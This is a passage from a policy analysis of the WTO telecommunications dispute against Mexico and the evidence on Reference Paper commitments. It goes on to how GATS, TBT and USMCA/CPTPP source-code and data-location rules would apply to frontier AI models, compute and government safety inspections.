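So the average rate was more than 75 per cent above the estimated maximum cost. The United States also offered other estimates, some with larger gaps, and cited wholesale prices elsewhere. A carrier could buy termination for 1.7 cents in Canada and 2.1 cents in Chile.

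Mexican carriers were also allowed to compensate each other for calls they had not carried, which suggested that each call brought in a good deal more than it cost to complete. If the settlement rate had only covered that cost, a carrier that lost a call would have lost no money and needed no compensation.

Mexico did not challenge the American calculations and declined the panel's invitation to submit its own. It relied instead on benchmarks from the ITU and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. USTR replied that these benchmarks had never been presented as measures of cost. The panel concluded that the gap was too wide for whatever flexibility the term "cost-oriented" allows.

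The panel interpreted "cost-oriented" rates as rates "brought into a defined relation to known costs or cost principles", and held that the relevant costs are those of supplying the interconnection itself. It found long-run incremental cost consistent with that meaning. Regulators can probably use other methods, since the panel recognised that more than one was possible. But profits that the incumbent loses to a competitor, which America's local telephone companies had wanted rates to cover, would be hard to defend as a cost of supplying interconnection.

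### A cartel required by law

The United States also invoked the duty to prevent anti-competitive practices. Price-fixing is not among the Reference Paper's examples, but the panel decided that both price-fixing and market-sharing counted. It found that the uniform rate had the effects of a price-fixing cartel and that proportional return had the effects of a market-sharing agreement.

Mexico objected that its carriers were only obeying the law. The European Communities, a third party in the case, agreed on this point, arguing that no company can restrict competition where the government does not allow any. The panel answered that the commitments exist to limit what governments may do by regulation. Otherwise, a government could excuse its incumbent's conduct by making it compulsory, and the Reference Paper would have very little force. Neven and Mavroidis dispute much of the ruling but accept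 this part, arguing that a government's domestic legislation shouldn't be able to override its international promises.

Neven and Mavroidis are less persuaded that the Reference Paper covers cartels at all. Governments had dealt with restrictive business practices elsewhere in the GATS, where they promised only to consult each other about complaints. The panel read more into the Reference Paper by relying on a dictionary, the Havana Charter (a 1940s trade treaty that never took effect), a non-binding OECD recommendation and the competition laws of some WTO members. Neven and Mavroidis think the panel in effect invented an obligation. The text gives the panel some support, though. It refers to suppliers who "alone or together" are a major supplier, and it is difficult to see why it includes "together" if joint conduct was never a concern.

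### What the United States lost

The panel held that the GATS Annex on Telecommunications protects telephone companies as well as their business customers, so Mexico's excessive rates breached the Annex too.

The rest of the Annex claim concerned what Mexico calls commercial agencies, companies that own no network and resell capacity leased from those that do. Mexico had promised to let foreign-owned agencies set up in the country once it issued the necessary regulations, and more than five years later it had issued none. The panel found a breach here too. Mexico cited a clause in the Annex that lets developing countries restrict access to strengthen their own networks, but it had not written any such restriction into its schedule, and the panel declined to infer one.

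The United States lost its claim on leased lines that cross the border. American carriers had wanted to rent a line into Mexico and feed calls straight into the local network without paying the settlement rate. This practice, called international simple resale, had helped push prices down in other countries. The panel read Mexico's schedule as opening cross-border service only to carriers that use their own networks, so Mexico could go on banning the practice. American carriers still had to go through the Mexican gateways, though they had won the right to a reasonable price for doing so.

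### Was Mexico importing a service or exporting one?

The objection with the widest consequences comes from Neven and Mavroidis, who argue that Mexico was exporting call termination and had made no promise about its exports. A caller in Chicago pays an American carrier, and that sale crosses no border. The American carrier then pays Telmex to finish the call. That sale does cross the border, but the seller is Mexican. Australia had described termination in much the same way during the negotiations in 1994. Neven and Mavroidis conclude that the panel should have dismissed the case.

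They add that the Reference Paper makes sense only for foreign companies that have set up locally. Its non-discrimination rule compares the treatment of "like services", and a call within Mexico City is not much like a call from abroad. Its universal service principle can hardly require Mexico to ensure that every American can call Mexico. And if the ban on anti-competitive practices covers exports, the United States may be violating it too, because the Webb–Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts American export cartels from antitrust law.

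Mexico's schedule is part of the answer. USTR's *Comments of the United States on Mexico's Answers to the Panel's Questions* pointed out that the service codes Mexico had copied into the schedule describe a telephone service in which one carrier hands calls to another. Mexico had also filled in the entry for cross-border supply. Neven and Mavroidis acknowledge that their analysis seems to leave local establishment as the only way to import a telephone service. If so, Mexico's cross-border entry promised almost nothing, and a panel has good reason to avoid a reading that makes a commitment meaningless.

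The export argument also depends on who pays for the call. If the person in Guadalajara paid, the American carrier would be selling to a customer in Mexico, and the same call would be a Mexican import. The GATS does not define the consumer as the person who pays. Neven and Mavroidis concede that they are uncomfortable making so much depend on a billing convention, and that the panel's result could be defended on the grounds that high termination charges reduce the service reaching people in Mexico. They object that the panel never made that argument, which seems fair. The result is defensible, but the panel treated the direction of trade as obvious when it wasn't.

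Sherman (2005), in *Clarifying the meaning of WTO telecommunications obligations*, defended the panel against its critics. Sherman had taken part in the basic telecommunications negotiations and was a consultant to the WTO on services trade, so was well placed to know what the negotiators had discussed but was hardly neutral. Sherman argued that much of the criticism came from misreading the obligations, not knowing the negotiating history and exaggerating what the panel had decided. The two sides disagree about that history. Neven and Mavroidis found no mention of "international interconnection" in the negotiating record, and no government that had scheduled a commitment on exporting termination.

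If the panel was right, a government can owe duties to a foreign company that has no office, licence or equipment in its territory. Ordinary market-opening promises let foreign sellers in, but here Mexico had to control the price its own dominant company charged foreigners. This matters for any attempt to guarantee foreign customers access to AI models.

The duty arises only if the government has adopted the Reference Paper's interconnection rules and has scheduled cross-border supply of the service in question. In Mexico's case it covered only foreign carriers with networks of their own. A later panel could decide differently, because the ruling binds only the two governments in the dispute and neither appealed, so the WTO's Appellate Body never considered the point.

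### Could a trade panel judge the cost of a telephone call?

Sidak and Singer thought the ruling confirmed the doubts that Noam and Drake had raised about trade panels. In 227 pages and 1,052 footnotes, the panel cited no scholarly work of economics, and it used dictionaries to define economic terms. Neven and Mavroidis add that the panel could have consulted outside experts but declined to. They were surprised that panelists with no particular experience in the field chose a pricing standard that specialists were still arguing about.

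The economic objection is serious. Most of the cost of a telephone network is fixed, because the cables and exchanges cost about the same whether or not anybody calls. A price that covers only the extra cost of each additional call may leave the fixed costs uncovered. Telmex also had to serve remote areas, and Mexico had no universal service fund to pay for it. Sidak and Singer argue that Mexico had chosen to recover these costs through the settlement rate and was entitled to do so. Neven and Mavroidis also question the rule's efficiency. Economists often recommend recovering fixed costs through larger mark-ups where customers are least sensitive to price, so a uniform rate based on incremental cost may not be the best rule, particularly for a poorer country.

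But the argument is a weak defence of Mexico's actual rules. Proportional return gave every gateway operator a share of the inflated fee, including those with no duty to serve anyone, and Neven and Mavroidis themselves wonder why a regulator would do that to pay for rural telephones. It would also be hard to show that a surcharge hidden in the price of foreign calls was transparent and competitively neutral, as the universal service principle requires. The panel was also less committed to incremental cost than its critics suggest. It called the method consistent with the text and noted that Mexican law already required it.

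Sidak and Singer also dispute that Telmex had market power. They would define the market as all calls between the United States and Mexico, in either direction, because a family split between Texas and Jalisco can have the Mexican relatives place the call if calling Mexico becomes expensive. The panel had found no evidence that people substitute calls in one direction for calls in the other. Even if some families do, Mexican law had forbidden Telmex's competitors to undercut it, so a detailed study of its market power seems unnecessary.

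Expertise probably didn't decide this case. The rates were far above a ceiling calculated from Telmex's own prices, Mexico offered no figures of its own, and the government had created the cartel by regulation. A panel could reach the right answer on those facts with fairly crude methods. It would find the case much harder if the rate were 10 per cent above a disputed estimate and the regulator had honestly tried to choose between two competing cost models.

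### How Mexico complied

Mexico did not appeal. Neven and Mavroidis suspect that the ruling suited parts of its government that had tried to weaken Telmex before and met political resistance, because they could now say the WTO had forced the change.

Mexico and the United States exchanged letters on 1 June 2004, the day the WTO adopted the panel's report. In the letters, which appear in the WTO's *Mexico Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services* (2004), Mexico said it did not share the panel's interpretation but agreed to comply within 13 months. It had two months to abolish the uniform rate, proportional return and Telmex's exclusive right to negotiate, and the full 13 months to introduce regulations allowing commercial agencies established in Mexico to resell long-distance and international service. The United States accepted that Mexico would keep its ban on international simple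 resale.

Mexico published the resale regulations on 12 August 2005, about six weeks late by that timetable, and the United States declared itself satisfied at the end of the month without ever having to retaliate. *Telecommunications and the World Trade Organization*, a World Bank study by Wellenius, Galarza and Guermazi (2005), dates the successful completion of the plan to July.

The letters capped call rates at the levels Telmex and the American carriers had negotiated in May 2004, but did not set a price based on cost. The two governments only expected competition to produce reasonable and cost-oriented rates. Mexico could therefore comply by changing its rules, without anyone checking the new rates against cost.

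Rates had already been falling for some time. In 2000, charges of just over $1 billion on 5.5 billion minutes averaged about 18 cents a minute. By October 2002, before the panel first met with the parties, the average had fallen to 9.2 cents. The complaint may have contributed to this drop, but the FCC was also telling American carriers to keep negotiating Telmex's rates down towards cost. It is therefore difficult to tell how much the ruling itself lowered prices, though it clearly affected Mexico's regulations.

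Callers may also not have received all of the savings. The American government had promoted the case as a victory for families, citing an industry estimate of well over $1 billion in excess charges since 2000. But Sidak and Singer argue that three large carriers dominated the American end of the market, and that prices for calls to Mexico would have fallen further if they had competed harder.

Telmex remained powerful in Mexico. In March 2014, nearly ten years after the settlement, the country's new regulator, the IFT, declared Telmex and its sister companies the "preponderant" group in the sector and set special interconnection rates for them (*The Federal Telecommunications Institute Plenary Determines Asymetrical Rates for Interconnection Services*, 2014).

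## Did binding commitments change telecommunications regulation and markets?

Mexico is the only government to have lost a case under the Reference Paper, and it rewrote its rules afterward. Any effect on regulation elsewhere came without a ruling, so researchers have had to look for it in prices, networks and trade. All three changed a great deal after 1997, including in countries that had made no commitments.

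### Reform was spreading anyway

By 1999 the world had more than 84 nominally independent telecommunications regulators, up from ten before 1990, according to *The Role of Competition in Institutional Reform of Telecommunications*, an article on Sri Lanka. Most of the new regulators were in developing countries, whose governments had reasons to reform that had little to do with the WTO. Makaya's *The determinants of regulatory effectiveness in liberalised markets* mentions pressure from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and the wish to attract investment. *Regulatory Reforms in the Telecommunications Sector in Developing Countries*, which covers 50 countries between 1990 and 1998, attributes reform largely to domestic politics. Countries with a large financial sector and many urban consumers were more likely to reform, and countries whose incumbents had already invested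 heavily were less likely to.

Much of Africa reformed its telecommunications sector without making binding commitments. Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck (2006) report in *Telecommunications Services in Africa* that every African country in their data had a state monopoly on fixed lines in 1995, but only 44 per cent still did in 2004. For mobile service, the share fell from 70 per cent to under 10 per cent. Only seven African governments had promised market access in the 1997 deal, and six of those had attached the Reference Paper. The new regulatory frameworks still tended to match the Reference Paper's principles, because governments had drawn on the work of international telecommunications bodies and used aid money to hire experts.

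Governments wrote few of these reforms into their WTO schedules. Roy (2017), in *The Contribution of Services Trade Policies to Connectivity*, found the Reference Paper in 58 per cent of members' schedules. Of the 61 members without it, 31 were African. Roy, who works for the WTO, points out that governments without it may well apply the same principles, but can drop them without breaching a commitment. *Preferential frontiers in services trade governance* reports that, apart from newly admitted members, no government has made new market-opening commitments at the WTO since the Uruguay Round and the talks that extended it.

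A simple comparison of countries with and without the Reference Paper is likely to mislead because of a selection problem. The governments that signed were often the ones that already meant to reform. Suppose that in 1996 one government has already decided to break up its telephone monopoly, while another depends on its monopoly's profits, and only the first signs. Ten years later calls are cheaper in the first country, as they probably would have been without the treaty.

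Selection could also work the other way, because some governments signed to protect reforms they feared would stall. If many governments did this, a simple comparison would understate the commitment's effect on them.

### Prices and telephone lines

Much of the early research examined which reforms worked without considering trade commitments. Wallsten's *An Empirical Analysis* studied African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. Privatising the incumbent was associated with fewer telephone lines per person and less capacity to connect customers. Where the country also had a separate regulator, privatisation was associated with more capacity, and much of the shortfall in lines disappeared. This supports the thinking behind the Reference Paper, since an unsupervised private monopoly may be no better than a public one.

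In *An assessment of telecommunications reform in developing countries*, Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran studied ownership and competition in 86 countries from 1985 to 1999. Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck, reviewing this and similar work, report that competition and privatisation were generally associated with lower prices, more lines or higher productivity. But these studies are about domestic policies, which a government could adopt without a treaty.

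Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck then examined the commitments themselves in 177 countries and territories from 1997 to 2003. They scored each country 0 if it had made no regulatory commitment, 1 if it had made some other kind, and 2 if it had adopted the Reference Paper in whole or part. They compared these scores with the price of a three-minute call and the average subscriber's annual bill, controlling for income, population, technology, the number of operators and the quality of the regulator. Worldwide, adopting the Reference Paper was associated with lower mobile and local fixed-line prices on both measures. It had no clear association with the price of international calls, or with any price in Africa, where few countries had adopted it.

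The study also measured regulators directly, by multiplying a score for independence by the regulator's age. In Africa, more independent and experienced regulators were associated with lower annual bills for fixed lines, but in the world sample there was no clear association. This makes it hard to credit the Reference Paper with lower prices, because if it lowers them by improving regulators, better regulators should also be associated with lower prices. The measure may have been too crude to detect this, or adopting the Reference Paper may mainly identify governments that were serious about competition.

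Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck expected "political will" to affect both what a government promised and how its telephone market performed, so they used a statistical method that tries to remove the influence of such hidden traits. The method assumes that certain other characteristics, such as income and population, are unrelated to those traits. This is a strong assumption, because richer countries may also have governments that are better at carrying out reforms. Each country's Reference Paper score also stays the same throughout the period, so the study can't compare a country before and after it signed. The 2006 abstract states that adopting the Reference Paper "entails" lower prices. In the journal version, Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck (2009) changed this to "is associated with", which is as much as the method can support.

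### Trade

Other researchers have used gravity models to look for an effect on trade. A gravity model predicts how much two countries trade based on the size of their economies and the obstacles between them, such as distance or the lack of a common language. Researchers can then check whether countries with a particular policy trade more than the model predicts.

A 2020 study by Nordås, which compared the Reference Paper with European rules, examined imports of communications services between 1998 and 2012. Countries that had fully opened basic telecommunications in their schedules imported about 50 per cent more than countries with no commitments. The figure for the Reference Paper was about 45 per cent. Every country with the Reference Paper had also made market-opening commitments, so its figure should have been the larger one if the text had any additional effect. When Nordås compared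 each pair of countries with itself over time and allowed for economic growth, the estimates fell to about 13 per cent for full market opening and 11 per cent for the Reference Paper. The model could not separate the effects of the two commitments because they overlapped too closely.

A smaller dataset for 2013 to 2017 showed no link between the Reference Paper and imports of telecommunications services, but countries that had adopted it exported about 40 per cent more of these services. Nordås suggests that early reform had made their carriers more competitive. An equally plausible explanation is that countries with competitive carriers had been more willing to adopt it.

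The only countries in the 2020 study that adopted the Reference Paper during the period it covers were new WTO members, because existing members' commitments did not change. The new members had little choice about accepting it, which reduces the concern that only keen reformers signed. But they took on all their other WTO obligations on the same day, and any of those might have increased their imports.

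Imports may also be the wrong thing to measure. If a foreign carrier builds a network in Ghana and sells calls to Ghanaians, trade statistics don't count the sales as imports. Yet most foreign telecommunications business works this way, and the carriers that do it are the ones that most need the incumbent to connect them. Internet carriers in rich countries also often exchange traffic without charging each other, so no payment appears in the figures. Nordås acknowledges that the data are poor, but thinks the lack of an effect on imports is probably real. Even if it is, it is weak evidence about whether entrants got a fair deal from the incumbent.

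Better telecommunications regulation might also increase trade in other services that rely on the networks, such as software, accounting and customer support. In *Services Trade under the WTO*, Nordås (2026) finds that adopting the Reference Paper is associated with more services trade overall, and with a shift over time towards services that suppliers can deliver digitally. The study finds no evidence of a shift from commercial presence, where foreign companies sell through local offices, to cross-border supply, where they sell remotely.

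The method improves on the earlier one, mainly because it includes what each country buys from its own suppliers. If Kenyan companies buy more foreign software after Kenya adopts the Reference Paper only because business is good, they should buy more Kenyan software too. If purchases from abroad grow faster than purchases at home, something has made foreign suppliers easier to use. The model also controls for factors specific to the exporting country in a given year, the importing country in that year, and the two as a pair. It keeps pairs of countries that traded nothing, which simpler methods drop.

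This accounts for permanent differences between countries and for booms that help domestic and foreign sellers alike. It can't rule out that another reform adopted at about the same time, such as a new investment law, helped foreign sellers in particular.

Both of Nordås's results could be right, and Senegal is a possible example. It privatised its carrier, set up a regulator, adopted the Reference Paper and cut tariffs on computers. By Roy's figures, information and communications services later made up about a quarter of its services exports. One exporter, Call Me, was founded in 2002, runs call centres and handles visa appointments, and earns three quarters of its revenue outside Senegal. Cheap and reliable lines would increase such a company's exports without increasing Senegal's imports of telephone services. But Senegal made so many reforms at once that nobody can tell how much the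 Reference Paper contributed.

The evidence is stronger for the rules that countries apply. Roy cites a study of 165 countries, which found that mobile broadband use between 2001 and 2012 was 26.5 per cent higher in competitive markets. *Better Together* (Bellucci, Rubínová and Piermartini, 2023) examined 58 economies from 2014 to 2018 and found that ten more mobile broadband subscriptions per hundred people were associated with about 2 per cent lower trade costs. For digitally deliverable services, the effect of better connections was 80 per cent larger under the most open regulation than under typical regulation. *Better Together* measured the rules in force, whether or not a government had bound them at the WTO.

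### Independence on paper and in practice

If commitments work by improving regulators, the regulators in countries that signed should be independent. Belgium is bound by the Reference Paper through the European Union's schedule, but its regulator fails the OECD's stricter test of independence. The Belgian state also controls one of the country's largest carriers, which gives it a financial reason to interfere with the regulator. Independence from ministers would matter most where the state has such a reason.

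South Africa also adopted the Reference Paper. Using ITU data for 2004, Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck classed its regulator, created in 2000, as not independent, even though a committee of seven makes its decisions. Their criteria included the regulator's legal status, its budget and how its members were chosen.

But these tests all measure formal independence, such as whether a minister may overrule the regulator. They can't detect a minister privately pressing its chairman before an important decision. A regulator can also be separate from the incumbent and still protect it. Mexico's regulator was not part of Telmex, yet it rejected the lower rate that AT&T had agreed with one of Telmex's competitors. Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck tried to get a better measure of regulators' actual practice by counting their years of experience or their staff, but an old and well-staffed regulator may have had more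 time to develop close ties with the incumbent.

In 2018, according to Nordås, ten of the 45 countries in the OECD's database let carriers charge foreign operators differently from local ones for completing calls or delivering data. Four of them, the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary and the Netherlands, were bound by the Reference Paper. Nordås reads the ruling against Mexico as making such discrimination a breach. If that is right, these four governments were breaking a twenty-year-old commitment, and no trading partner had brought a panel case against them over it.

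### What the binding itself adds

The best evidence that binding commitments have an effect comes from commitments to open markets. *Elevating Services* (Roy 2019) cites recent studies in which services commitments increased trade, even after accounting for how open each market already was. Commitments that matched current practice increased trade more than those that left a government room to become more restrictive. So investors and exporters seem to value the assurance that a market will stay open, as well as the openness itself. It would be reasonable to expect them to value a promise to keep regulating the incumbent too, though these studies didn't test that.

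An assurance of this kind is hard to detect in average prices or trade flows. It matters most when a new government would like to restore the monopoly but decides against it to avoid disputes with other countries. Researchers could look for this effect more directly by comparing how often countries with and without Reference Paper commitments reversed their reforms.

On this evidence, binding regulatory principles can probably make it harder to undo reforms that a government has already chosen. The Mexican case shows that they can also occasionally force a change on a government that resists. But there is little sign that signing up to them turns a reluctant government into a good regulator. In an early version of their study, Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck found that commitments often did not seem to lead to reform.

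Nordås goes further, arguing that trade agreements should focus on market access and national treatment, perhaps with some non-binding principles, and leave regulatory details to specialised bodies such as the ITU. Part of the argument, repeated in *Services Trade Governance in the Digital Economy* (Nordås, 2021), is that negotiators trade concessions, so an unrelated dispute can delay a useful reform. That risk is real, but bargaining can also push governments further than they meant to go, as Noam and Drake thought it had in 1997. A specialised body without a dispute procedure would also have had a harder time getting Mexico to change its rules.

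## Which trade rules already apply to frontier models and computing power?

The WTO has no agreement on AI, but it has treaties on goods and services, and AI companies sell both. In a thesis on AI governance and trade law, Soprana concludes that a government's AI policy falls under the GATS to the extent that it affects trade in services. A government that regulates frontier models therefore already has trade obligations, most dating from the 1990s. Those obligations depend on whether the product is a good or a service and, for services, on what the government committed to in its GATS schedule.

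### Goods, services and downloaded weights

Chips and servers are goods, so they come under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on trade in goods. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* lists "AI-enabling" products by customs code, including processors, silicon wafers, argon and cleanroom clothing. Many governments have abolished tariffs on computer hardware under the Information Technology Agreement, although only 5 per cent of low-income WTO members have joined it.

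The other cases are less obvious. A bank that wants to use a foreign developer's model could do so in several ways:

| What the bank does | What crosses the border | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Buys servers to run AI models | Machines | Goods |
| Rents compute in a data centre abroad | Data | Computer service |
| Uses the model through the developer's interface | Questions and answers | Computer service, most likely |
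| Downloads the weights and runs the model itself | A file | Disputed |

WTO members have debated since 1998 whether downloaded software is a good or a service, and they still haven't settled it. A program on a disc is a good, and it seems odd for the same program to stop being one because the customer downloaded it. This argument fits model weights fairly well, since the bank can run the model for years without dealing with the developer again. But no object passes through customs, and the bank usually gets only a licence to use the file.

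Whether downloaded model weights count as goods or services matters because governments made general promises about goods but selective ones about services. Under the GATT, a government generally may not ban or cap imports of any product. Suppose a country with no commitments on computer services bans the most capable foreign models. If the weights are goods, the ban conflicts with the GATT unless an exception covers it. If they are services, the ban breaks no market access commitment, though the country must still treat suppliers from all WTO members alike.

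The WTO acknowledges that its subsidy rules apply only to goods. Trading partners can therefore use them to challenge some subsidies for making chips, but not a subsidy for an AI service.

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls the classification of generative AI a strategic choice because it determines which national regulations are permissible. The article argues that a general "goods" label is legally and strategically untenable, and analyses national AI rules as regulation of services. The services classification seems right for models used through an interface, where the computing happens on the developer's machines and the customer receives only the output. It is less convincing for downloaded weights, which an exporting country may well prefer to call goods, since it could then challenge import bans in countries that made no commitments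 on computer services.

### Reading a 1990s schedule

Most governments wrote their GATS schedules using a standard list of sectors, which refers to a United Nations product classification. The list's "computer and related services" category includes advice on installing hardware, software implementation, data processing and database services. Data processing includes time-sharing, the old practice of renting time on somebody else's computer, which is much the same as renting compute today but on a smaller scale.

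Using a model through an interface also fits data processing reasonably well, because a customer sends in text and a computer processes it and returns text. But governments were drafting their schedules in 1993, well before generative AI. The Taiwanese trade law bulletin 經貿法訊 (2024) points out that governments may say they could not have foreseen the technology when they made these commitments, because the market then consisted of commercial software.

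Earlier disputes suggest that this defence would be difficult. The United States had opened "other recreational services" in its schedule. When Antigua challenged American restrictions on online gambling, the United States argued that it had never meant to include gambling, but it lost on that point. The panel also held that a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet, unless the schedule provides otherwise. Under this principle, called technological neutrality, a commitment still applies when suppliers find a new way to deliver the service.

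China later argued that its commitment on distributing sound recordings covered only physical products such as discs. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that the terms were general enough for their coverage to change over time.

Technological neutrality may not extend to frontier models, though. A song is the same whether it is sold on a disc or over the internet, so only the delivery is new. A government could argue that a frontier model is a new service, and that a rule about means of delivery therefore doesn't apply. No panel has yet had to decide this for generative AI.

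A government could also argue that an AI service belongs to the sector in which it is used. A chatbot that drafts wills would then count as a legal service, and one that recommends treatments as a health service. The WTO mentions automated legal advice as a case where scholars see problems with classification and professional qualifications.

This argument matters because governments have opened computer services more often than most other sectors. Of 141 schedules, 84 include some commitment on computer services and 53 cover the whole sector. The average schedule has commitments in only about a third of service subsectors. If a panel classified AI services by their use, many would fall in sectors where the government had made no commitments.

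The European Union's trade agreement with South Korea distinguishes a computer service, such as hosting an application, from the service it makes possible. Online banking, for example, is treated as a banking service. By the same logic, a developer that sells a law firm access to a general-purpose model would be supplying a computer service, while a company that uses the model to sell legal advice would be supplying a legal service.

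That seems the best reading for frontier models, because the developer often doesn't know what the customer will use the model for. The answer is less clear when the developer sells a specialised product directly to the public. For example, a medical chatbot made and sold by the company that trained the model could reasonably be classified either way.

### What the three largest AI powers promised

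The United States and the European Union both opened computer services to foreign suppliers with almost no limits, except on bringing in staff from abroad. On the reading above, both have probably already promised foreign developers market access and national treatment for models offered through an interface.

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it opened hardware consultancy, software implementation and data processing to foreign companies. It did not limit the supply of these services from abroad, but it required foreign companies setting up in China to form joint ventures for some activities. Its list of data processing services included time-sharing, so a foreign cloud company has a good argument that China opened its market to rented computing power.

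Chinese regulators, however, license cloud computing as a value-added telecommunications service. China's schedule caps foreign ownership at 50 per cent for such services, which include online database retrieval. The same data centre could therefore belong to a sector that is largely open or to one where a foreign company needs a Chinese partner with at least half the shares. A foreign developer serving a model from inside China would face the same question about the compute the model runs on.

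However these services are classified, the commitments mostly stop governments from shutting out foreign suppliers. Where a government has scheduled computer services, foreign AI companies can also rely on the GATS Annex on Telecommunications, but only as customers of telecom operators. No rule comparable to the Reference Paper's interconnection duties requires governments to make a dominant cloud company rent computing power to its rivals or make a developer give competitors access to its model.

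The WTO wants governments to make more commitments on trade in services. It reports that in services sectors that use AI heavily, only 20 per cent of members have made full commitments and 23 per cent partial ones. It suggests that new commitments on cross-border supply could prevent undue restrictions, including licensing requirements. Here the WTO mainly wants to keep markets open and help poorer countries gain access to AI. A government considering a licence for dangerous models would want to know which requirements count as "undue" before making such a commitment.

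### Rules that apply without a promise

Even a government that has made no commitments on computer services in its WTO schedule owes most-favoured-nation treatment, so it generally can't admit American models but block similar Chinese ones solely because of their origin. It must also publish its general rules affecting trade in services. The GATT imposes similar duties on trade in chips. Its general ban on quantitative restrictions covers both exports and imports, so governments need an exception to defend export controls.

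Products that contain AI also come under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers regulations, standards, testing and certification for goods. Governments may regulate for safety, but they may not discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary to achieve their aim. They must generally base their rules on relevant international standards and notify other members of significant drafts early enough for them to comment. A regulation that follows a relevant international standard for a purpose such as safety is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

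A hospital robot with a model inside it is a good, so a rule requiring the robot to pass a safety test comes under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. If doctors use the same model through a browser, a similar test comes under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has much weaker rules on standards and notification. The WTO counted 811 transparency notifications to its services council by July 2025, of which 90 concerned digital regulation. Other governments may therefore learn about a draft rule for robots well before it takes effect, but learn about a rule for online models only after it becomes law.

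In practice the division is less strict. The European Union notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021, although the act covers standalone software as well as AI inside products such as toys. Members discussed it there from March 2022 to June 2023, raising the definition of an "AI system" and the possibility that authorities could demand source code during certification. The notification let other governments comment, but it didn't settle whether the TBT Agreement applies to a chatbot.

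In a specific trade concern, one government questions another's measure in a WTO committee, usually without starting a formal dispute. The WTO put the number of these concerns focused on AI at 80 when it launched its 2025 report.

Most of these 80 concerns were about hardware and materials rather than AI regulation. The WTO attributes 71 to goods such as chips, wafers, gallium and germanium. Members raised 38 of these in the TBT Committee, 18 in the Council for Trade in Goods, 14 in the Committee on Market Access and one in the Committee on Import Licensing. The services council had heard only six concerns, which related broadly to the digital economy and mostly involved matters such as cybersecurity and data flows. The goods and services concerns add up to 77, so the figure of 80 is presumably rounded or includes a few others.

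The six services concerns were also harder to resolve, because governments often justified their measures on national security grounds. So members have an active forum for complaints about chips, but have rarely used the one best suited to complaints about access to models.

### When may a government ask for the code?

Some newer trade agreements restrict regulators more directly by forbidding governments from demanding a foreign company's source code. Companies wanted this protection because governments might pass their code to local competitors. By the WTO's count, 7 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements have a clause on source code.

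The version in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) is among the strictest. Under Article 19.16, a government may not require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. The clause protects companies from the other two countries, so it restricts how Canada treats an American developer but not how the United States treats its own.

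As an exception, regulators and courts may demand the code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives notes. They must protect it against unauthorised disclosure.

Critics think this is too narrow. *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects that a regulator may need to see the code before it can show grounds for an investigation, and that help would come only after somebody had documented harm. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) warns that source-code clauses hinder audits and conformity checks, and proposes revising the clauses. An article in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options* (2026) contends that the USMCA keeps Canada's labour regulators from meaningfully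 auditing AI systems.

Suppose Canada passed a law that barred American developers from selling a frontier model there until Canada's safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had inspected it. How far would the clause prevent that inspection?

The clause does not apply if the institute tests the model through an interface, for example by trying to get help with making a weapon, because the institute is not asking for source code. It can learn a lot from such tests, but not everything. The clause covers only what a government requires, so a developer can always share its code voluntarily.

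Weights are probably outside the clause too, because they are numbers produced by training, not code written by programmers. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result, and protects it only as expressed in source code. Applying the clause to weights would stretch its present wording. A developer could reasonably argue for rewriting it to cover them, on the grounds that weights determine what the model does and are worth more than the code.

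Training code, the program that produced the weights, is clearly source code, but a dispute over whether the clause protects it could go either way. The clause forbids demanding a program's source code as a condition for selling or using that program or a product containing it. A Canadian customer uses the finished model and never receives the training code, so Canada could argue that the clause doesn't apply. The developer would reply that Canada had made access to the code a condition of entering the market, which is what the clause was meant to prevent.

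Even if the clause applies, Canada might be able to use the exception. Its wording is more generous than Public Citizen suggests, because an "inspection" or "examination" can take place without any prior harm. Bank examiners, for example, visit banks that aren't suspected of wrongdoing. An examination of one named model before its release looks specific enough for the exception, but a standing order for every developer to deposit all its code with the government probably doesn't.

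The exception also allows disclosure only to a regulatory body or judicial authority. A private auditor might not qualify, nor might a safety institute that advises the government but has no regulatory powers. Canada could reduce this risk by giving the institute legal powers to inspect, or by having a regulator demand the code and bring in the institute's experts.

The source code clause in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and Australia, is narrower in some respects than the USMCA's. It applies only to mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure and doesn't mention algorithms. Governments may require a company to modify its code to comply with the law but, unlike in the USMCA, there is no express exception for investigations. Public Citizen treats the CPTPP as the less restrictive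 of the two, which is fair for specialised software. For a chatbot with millions of users, a regulator might be better off with the USMCA's exception.

In 2021 New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, found that the CPTPP's source-code clause breached the Treaty of Waitangi. Māori technology experts had warned of bias in the design and training data of algorithms. New Zealand then decided to leave such clauses out of its agreements.

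The USMCA also limits governments' power to dictate where compute is located. Policy Options explains that, under Article 19.12, Canada may not require a foreign company to use or locate computing facilities in Canada as a condition of doing business there. The CPTPP has a similar rule but makes an exception for legitimate public policy objectives, while under the USMCA governments must rely on narrower general exceptions. A Canadian rule requiring the most dangerous models to run only in Canadian data centres, where officials can inspect the machines, would therefore be easier to defend under the CPTPP.

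### Washington changes its mind

The United States did more than most countries to spread source-code clauses, and for years it supported one in the WTO's e-commerce talks. The European Union, Japan and Canada also supported one, while China and many developing countries were opposed. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for proposals on source code, data flows and the location of computing facilities, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic debate about regulating large technology companies. Its existing agreements containing such clauses stayed in force.

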